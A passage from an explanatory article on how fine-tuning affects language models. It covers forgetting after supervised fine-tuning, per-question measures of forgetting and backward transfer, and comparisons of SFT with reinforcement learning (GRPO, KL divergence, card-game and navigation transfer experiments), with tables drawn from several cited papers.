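The harsher steps used three times the learning rate. Repeating the same texts made the model fragile, but this didn't show up in its score after the first stage. Kopiczko and colleagues found large benefits from repetition when they measured at that stage. The damage varied widely between runs. In the harsher instruction test, the model trained on repeated solutions lost between 13 and 61 points more than the one trained on each solution once.

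Sheikh opened the reasoning block for the model when measuring all these scores. Without this step, every model checked after the harsher instruction training stopped reasoning and solved about a third of the problems or fewer. That included the base model, which had skipped the first stage. It scored 95.6 percent with the block opened, so most of its apparent loss came from no longer starting to reason on its own.

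Opening the block wasn't enough for the model trained on repeated solutions, which often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. Adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped early recovered 41 percent of its extra loss after the harsher instruction training, but only 6.5 percent after the training on bare answers. By a standard Sheikh had set in advance, this counted as a loss of competence.

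Sheikh overturned that conclusion with more training. Five steps on 160 new maths solutions closed 98 percent of the gap left by the harsher instruction training. Those solutions might have retaught some maths, so Sheikh also tried 20 steps on chat responses that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no maths. This closed 98 percent of the gap after the instruction training and 97 percent after the training on bare answers. A few hundred chat responses can't teach competition maths, so the skill must have survived. If prompts fail to restore an ability, that is therefore poor evidence that training has erased it.

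### When the loss is real

Longer fine-tuning can cause losses that are harder to undo. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on data that lacked some of the grammar's rules. After moderate training on this data, the network relearned most levels of the missing rules much faster than a new network could learn them, so it had evidently kept some knowledge of them. After much longer training, this advantage had almost gone, and the network relearned some levels more slowly than a new one would. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) similarly distinguishes a loss of access to all old facts together from a slower erosion of individual facts.

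Recovery is less surprising after LoRA training than after full fine-tuning, because LoRA trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general capabilities while giving similar gains on the target task.

### Counting answers lost and gained

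An average score can hide losses, because newly correct answers cancel out newly wrong ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares question by question nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage of training. It defines forgetting, $F$, as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Backward transfer is the share that the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards.

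On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are lucky guesses. If $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training and each question has $k$ options, the corrected measure is

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

Suppose a model scores 70 percent on four-option questions both before and after fine-tuning, but 12 percent of its answers have changed from right to wrong and another 12 percent from wrong to right. The correction for guessing subtracts 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percentage points, from the first group, so 9 percent of the answers count as forgotten even though the average score is the same.

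The correction can be too small. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options also scores 70 percent. If it learns nothing and forgets nothing but guesses again on the second test, 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 7.5 percent, of its answers will change from right to wrong, and the formula removes only 3 of those points. The noise may be smaller in practice. Harmon and colleagues think training barely changed INTELLECT-2, which showed 1.3 percent forgetting and 1.4 percent backward transfer.

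| Stage of training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Reasoning traces, from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| About 1,000 traces, from an instruction-tuned model | s1.1-7B | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| The same | s1.1-32B | 3.9% | 6.2% |
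| Many traces, from an instruction-tuned model | OpenThinker-7B | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| The same | OpenThinker2-32B | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Many code traces, from an instruction-tuned model | Nemotron code reasoning, 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |

Larger models usually forgot less. Small sets of traces did little damage, but the results for large sets varied widely, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the variation. Training on a mixture of subjects generally caused less forgetting than training on maths or code alone. These comparisons are between published models that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of the data.

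Training OpenThinker-7B improved its maths but worsened its results in other subjects, which testing it only on maths would not have revealed. Its score on AIME'24 more than doubled. Across six sets of maths problems, it gained correct answers on 18.9 percent of questions and lost them on 4.6 percent. On commonsense questions, the gains were 6.1 percent and the losses 18.1 percent, and in history, law and other liberal arts, the gains were 5.5 percent and the losses 15.8 percent.

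Some of the measured forgetting still comes from the format of the prompts and answers. One code-trained model answered with the number instead of the letter when the options were numbers, and others put their answers inside Python programs. Models given only extra pretraining on code seemed to have forgotten far more when they got a plain question than when the prompt included a few solved examples. Harmon and colleagues therefore used solved examples for all base models. As a check, they also had a language model extract the answers, which reduced the most extreme losses but didn't change the overall pattern.

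## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better

In most of the experiments so far, a model learned to copy responses that another model or a person had written. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers trains it on its own attempts. The model tries each question several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO, a common version, scores each attempt against the others for the same question:

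$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, for example 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Nobody has to write worked solutions, but the model must already succeed some of the time.

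### A card game and a walk through a city

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on tasks whose rules they could change. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, released in 2024.

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, with the new values given in the prompt. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a solution under the old rule is 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1. Under the new rule it is 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3.

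In V-IRL, the model follows walking directions through real city streets. During training it gave each turn as a compass direction, such as "north", but in the test it had to use relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first trained the model with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, which for navigation is the share of individual steps that were correct.

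| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Under the old rules, SFT fell clearly short of reinforcement learning only on the card game with images, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) lists old-rule gains that apparently come from the same reinforcement learning runs. Scores on the text version of the card game rose 15.3 points under the old rule, but less than a quarter of that gain carried over to the new one. In text navigation, 11.0 of the 15.0 points carried over.

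The card-game gain also depended on how often the model received feedback. A checking program reported what was wrong with each answer and let the model try again. Reinforcement learning added only 0.5 points under the new rule with one check, compared with 6.0 points with up to ten. Without SFT first, reinforcement learning failed completely because the program could not score the base model's rambling replies.

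The drop in navigation accuracy from 81 percent of steps to 1 percent is hard to explain as a loss of reasoning. More likely, the model kept naming compass directions.

### Fixed prompts and missing traces

Lin and colleagues, whose Sokoban models ignored new names for the moves, found the same problem in the card game. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers alone, with face cards always worth 10. The model solved none of the test problems where face cards counted as 5. When they showed it a changed rule but scored its answers by the old one, it solved 68 percent, close to its ordinary score of 71 percent.

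They then varied the face-card values in the training prompts, added reasoning traces, or did both.

| Training | Face cards worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Traces, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| Traces, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
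| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training on varied rules solved most of the problem when face cards counted as 5, but had little effect on the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. Under that rule, the model has to read a new definition and calculate with 11, 12 and 13, which never appeared as card values in the training data. Traces helped with both, probably because they let the model work through unfamiliar numbers one step at a time.

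This is good evidence that SFT can produce models that follow new rules. It doesn't show that developers can do without reinforcement learning, because the traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same game with reinforcement learning. They also used the test scores to pick each method's best checkpoint, which makes every row's score somewhat higher than it would be in practice.

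Fixed prompts can't explain everything that Chu and colleagues found. In another experiment, they kept the rules the same and changed only the images, training on black cards and testing on red ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the red cards from 23.6 to 41.2 percent, while SFT lowered it to 13.7 percent. Lin and colleagues tested only text, not images.

### Matching the amount of data

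Most comparisons also give reinforcement learning more data than SFT. With eight attempts per question, the model trains on eight responses, while a typical SFT dataset has one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and averaged its scores on 12 tests outside maths, in subjects such as science, planning and everyday physics. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT's results depended on who wrote the responses and how many there were.

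| SFT data | Written by Qwen3-14B | Written by the model trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct response per question (about 15,000) | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| As many responses as in reinforcement learning (about 138,000) | 36.7 | 43.7 |

With matched data, SFT did as well as reinforcement learning only when it was trained on responses from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. When it was trained on responses from the stronger Qwen3-14B, it scored 7 points lower than reinforcement learning.

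A mixture with 10 percent of its responses from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4, and Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning. The evidence is weak because the lead is 0.6 points, about the same as its standard error from the choice of test questions, and each method had only one training run. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture led by 0.1 points.

About 71 percent of the responses in the larger datasets had wrong final answers, yet including them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong attempts still contain sound steps. They also found that repeating a smaller set of responses for the same amount of computation worked less well, unlike in the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues. They attribute this to larger sets containing more of the rarer solution methods. SFT trains a model to use each method about as often as it appears in the data, while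 reinforcement learning rewards any method that works. They proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer with simplified data, which is much smaller and simpler than a 7-billion-parameter model.

The 12-test average probably exaggerates the differences in reasoning. Almost nine tenths of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from four tests. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the untuned model scored 9.2 percent, about what guessing would give with ten options. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B response per question, the model scored 1.1 percent on that test but solved 75 percent of MATH500, so most of its MMLU-Pro answers must have been unreadable. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70 percent of the gap between that model and the one trained with reinforcement learning.

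Reinforcement learning may also select better questions. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) look to the training data to explain reinforcement learning's advantage. Hou and colleagues describe their explanation as an implicit filter for questions of medium difficulty. The GRPO formula shows how such a filter would work. If a model solves a question 95 percent of the time, all eight attempts will be correct in 66 percent of cases, and the question will then have no effect on training. If the model solves it half the time, this happens in less than 1 percent of cases. SFT trains on both easy and impossible questions unless someone removes them.

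### Maths training and everything else

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 published reasoning models. They divided each model's average relative gain outside maths by its average relative gain in maths. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently scored higher on this index. SFT models often had negative values on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation.

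The index can be misleading because a large relative gain on one test can dominate it. One SFT model scored 741.5 percent on other reasoning tasks, mainly because its score on a planning test rose from 10.7 to 69.3 percent. The published models also differ in much more than their training method. Huan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same maths problems. They used correct traces from Qwen3-32B for SFT and only the final answers for reinforcement learning.

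| Average of four tests | Untuned | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

SFT on maths transferred well to other reasoning, with a gain of 15 points compared with 21 for reinforcement learning. The two methods differed most on the last group of tasks, where the SFT model scored 1.7 percent on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 2.3 percent on HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises invented claims. Such low scores suggest that it often failed to answer in the expected form. Ren and colleagues trained a Qwen3-14B base model for eight passes on traces from the same teacher. Its instruction following dipped and then ended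 slightly above its starting level, so the loss isn't inevitable.

Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model from its original version. One measure was KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and large if $P$ often produces outputs to which $Q$ assigns low probability. On instruction-following prompts, it was 0.019 for reinforcement learning and 0.283 for a second SFT model, trained on responses without long reasoning. On maths, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

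The researchers also compared the models' choices of individual tokens. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained with reinforcement learning used 14 tokens that the original model ranked differently. An SFT model used 158, including "Wait" six times. It had evidently learned habits from maths traces and applied them to a task that didn't need them.

Another measure supports this explanation less well. Huan and colleagues tracked the average position of the models' internal states and found that reinforcement learning moved them least. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for SFT on long traces, while the scores were 53.2 and 21.1 percent. Such a small difference in shift can't explain why SFT scored so much lower.

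The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer to on-policy data, meaning responses generated by the model being trained. Reinforcement learning always uses such data, but supervised training can use it too, and the paper reports that transfer depended on whether the data was on-policy, regardless of the training method. The 7-point advantage that Hou and colleagues found for responses from a closely related model also supports this explanation.

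### Why a model's own responses do less damage

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that how much a model forgets depends on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original, measured on the new task. Many models can solve a task equally well. Reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a question has two kinds of correct response. The original model gives the first kind 30 percent of the time and the second kind 2 percent of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Reinforcement learning could make it always right by removing the wrong responses and scaling up the correct ones in proportion, to 94 and 6 percent. The new model's divergence from the original would be $\ln(1/0.32)$, or 1.14. If a teacher always writes the second kind of response, SFT pushes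 the model towards giving only that kind, with a divergence of $\ln(1/0.02)$, or 3.91. Both models would always answer correctly, but the SFT model's divergence would be more than three times as large. Because the model uses the same parameters for every other task, the larger change is more likely to disrupt its performance elsewhere.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared how much SFT and reinforcement learning made Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters forget. The researchers trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown number game, then tested it on the other two tasks and on maths and safety. SFT on responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caused the most forgetting. SFT on correct responses that the model itself had written before training also caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did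 for a similar gain on the new task. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data.

The usual intuition about KL divergence predicts the opposite, that reinforcement learning should make a model lose old skills sooner than SFT does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the two methods correspond to the two directions of the formula. SFT takes samples from the target and minimises $\text{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})$, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the target produces, so the model should spread its probability widely. Reinforcement learning takes samples from the model and minimises $\text{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{target})$, which penalises the model for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target.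 A model can avoid that penalty by concentrating on one part of the target distribution, and could lose skills that fall outside it.

Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, the intuition was right. Covering 90 percent of the new task reduced the model's overlap with the old knowledge, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.64 with SFT's direction and by 0.70 with reinforcement learning's. When the model had two curves, reinforcement learning moved the second to the new task and barely changed the first. SFT took probability from the first curve, which reduced the overlap by 0.12. Real language models presumably resemble the second case more, since they can already respond in many ways, but the simulation is only an illustration.

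The experiments with language models are stronger evidence. Many reinforcement learning programs penalise the model for moving away from its original version, which could explain the reduced forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed this penalty and got similar results, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Fresh data did help, as SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new responses at the start of each pass. Responses from before training weren't enough, probably because they no longer matched what the model would write after it began to change. Generating responses once per pass also takes less computation than generating them at every step, as reinforcement learning does.

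### An early peak and a partial recovery

Jin and colleagues repeated the card-game experiment but tested the model throughout SFT. Llama's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140, then fell until training ended at checkpoint 1,100. Accuracy under the old rule kept improving, so ordinary test scores did not reveal the decline. Reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint raised new-rule accuracy, as Chu and colleagues had found, but generally not above the early peak. On this account, reinforcement learning mostly restored the accuracy that the model had lost during longer SFT.

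It did so only from some starting points. Jin and colleagues applied GRPO to 16 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B. These are averages of their results over three ranges:

| SFT checkpoints | Old rule, SFT only | Old rule, after GRPO | New rule, SFT only | New rule, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 | 25.8% | 26.4% | 18.2% | 15.7% |
| 400 to 1,100 | 41.7% | 43.4% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| 1,200 to 1,600 | 62.9% | 64.2% | 15.1% | 9.6% |

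With 234 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the result at any single checkpoint is not convincing. The pattern across all 16 is more convincing, because GRPO raised new-rule accuracy at all eight checkpoints in the middle range and lowered it at the other eight.

Jin and colleagues explain the limits by noting that a model gets little useful feedback if it almost always fails or succeeds. They estimate from the Llama runs, which used another algorithm, that recovery needs an old-rule accuracy of roughly 40 to 80 percent. That range doesn't fit Qwen, whose last five checkpoints scored between 61 and 68 percent, because GRPO made all of them worse under the new rule.

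They also looked for the change in the model's weights. Any weight matrix can be written as $W = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each direction. Restoring the strengths to their values at the early peak had almost no effect. Restoring some of the directions recovered part of Llama's new-rule accuracy but made little difference to Qwen's. Rotated directions may therefore partly explain Llama's result, but they are not a general explanation.

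The early peak looks like the reverse of the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues found, but the difference in response length could explain this. Ren and colleagues trained on long traces, which their models often failed to finish at first. The card-game responses are a few short lines, so a model can learn their format almost at once. Jin and colleagues found that their model had done so by checkpoint 50.

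The tests also differ in whether the training data contradicts them. Every card-game training example counts a king as 10, which is wrong under the new rule, so further training strengthens the mistake. Maths traces don't contradict science questions in this way. Lin and colleagues removed much of the failure by varying the rule in the training prompts, which supports this explanation.

However, when Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Open-R1, a set of maths traces, its instruction-following score fell from 54.2 to 39.4 percent over 2,400 checkpoints and did not recover. In these runs, the model scored highest before training, so there was no "early peak" during it. The small model may have been too weak to benefit from the traces, as Qwen3-1.7B was in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Further reinforcement learning on maths recovered part of the loss. For the 7-billion-parameter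 version, the average over six tests outside the training task fell from 55.3 to 51.1 percent during SFT, then rose to 54.6 percent after reinforcement learning.

### When reinforcement learning doesn't transfer

Gains from reinforcement learning can also stay within the training domain, as they did in Abbood and colleagues' experiments on questions about time. Reinforcement learning can damage other abilities too, even though the model trains on its own attempts. After Jin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 steps of GRPO without any SFT first, its score on the AIME'24 maths competition rose slightly, from 12.1 to 13.3 percent, but its score on GPQA science questions fell from 33.9 to 15.2 percent and its safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5. The final GPQA score is worse than guessing, so many of the answers were probably unreadable. Jin and colleagues blame the model's limited skill at the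 task, which would have given it poor feedback. However, when Hou and colleagues also applied GRPO directly to a Qwen2.5-7B model, its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 22.7 to 30.3.

### Choosing a starting point for reinforcement learning

Developers often use SFT to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that the SFT model with the highest score isn't reliably the best one to start from, because SFT scores can be biased towards datasets with simple or very similar examples. Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, improved faster during SFT on the shortest examples than on randomly chosen ones, but such a lead didn't reliably predict how well a model would do after reinforcement learning.

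An SFT model that scores higher than another can fall behind it after reinforcement learning. In a hypothetical case, one model always solves the same 60 percent of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. The first scores higher, 60 percent against 50, but it gets no useful feedback from reinforcement learning because all its attempts at any given problem receive the same reward. The second gets useful feedback on every problem. Sampling many answers to each problem would reveal this difference before the compute-heavy reinforcement learning stage begins.

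Yu and colleagues review conflicting evidence on whether to use SFT before reinforcement learning. One group found that SFT helps mainly when the base model is weak and can do harm when it is strong. Another found that early SFT checkpoints make better starting points than later ones, which fits the decline that Jin and colleagues saw. A third traced some reported advantages of more elaborate methods to bugs in the training software. After fixing them, the group got the best results from plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning.
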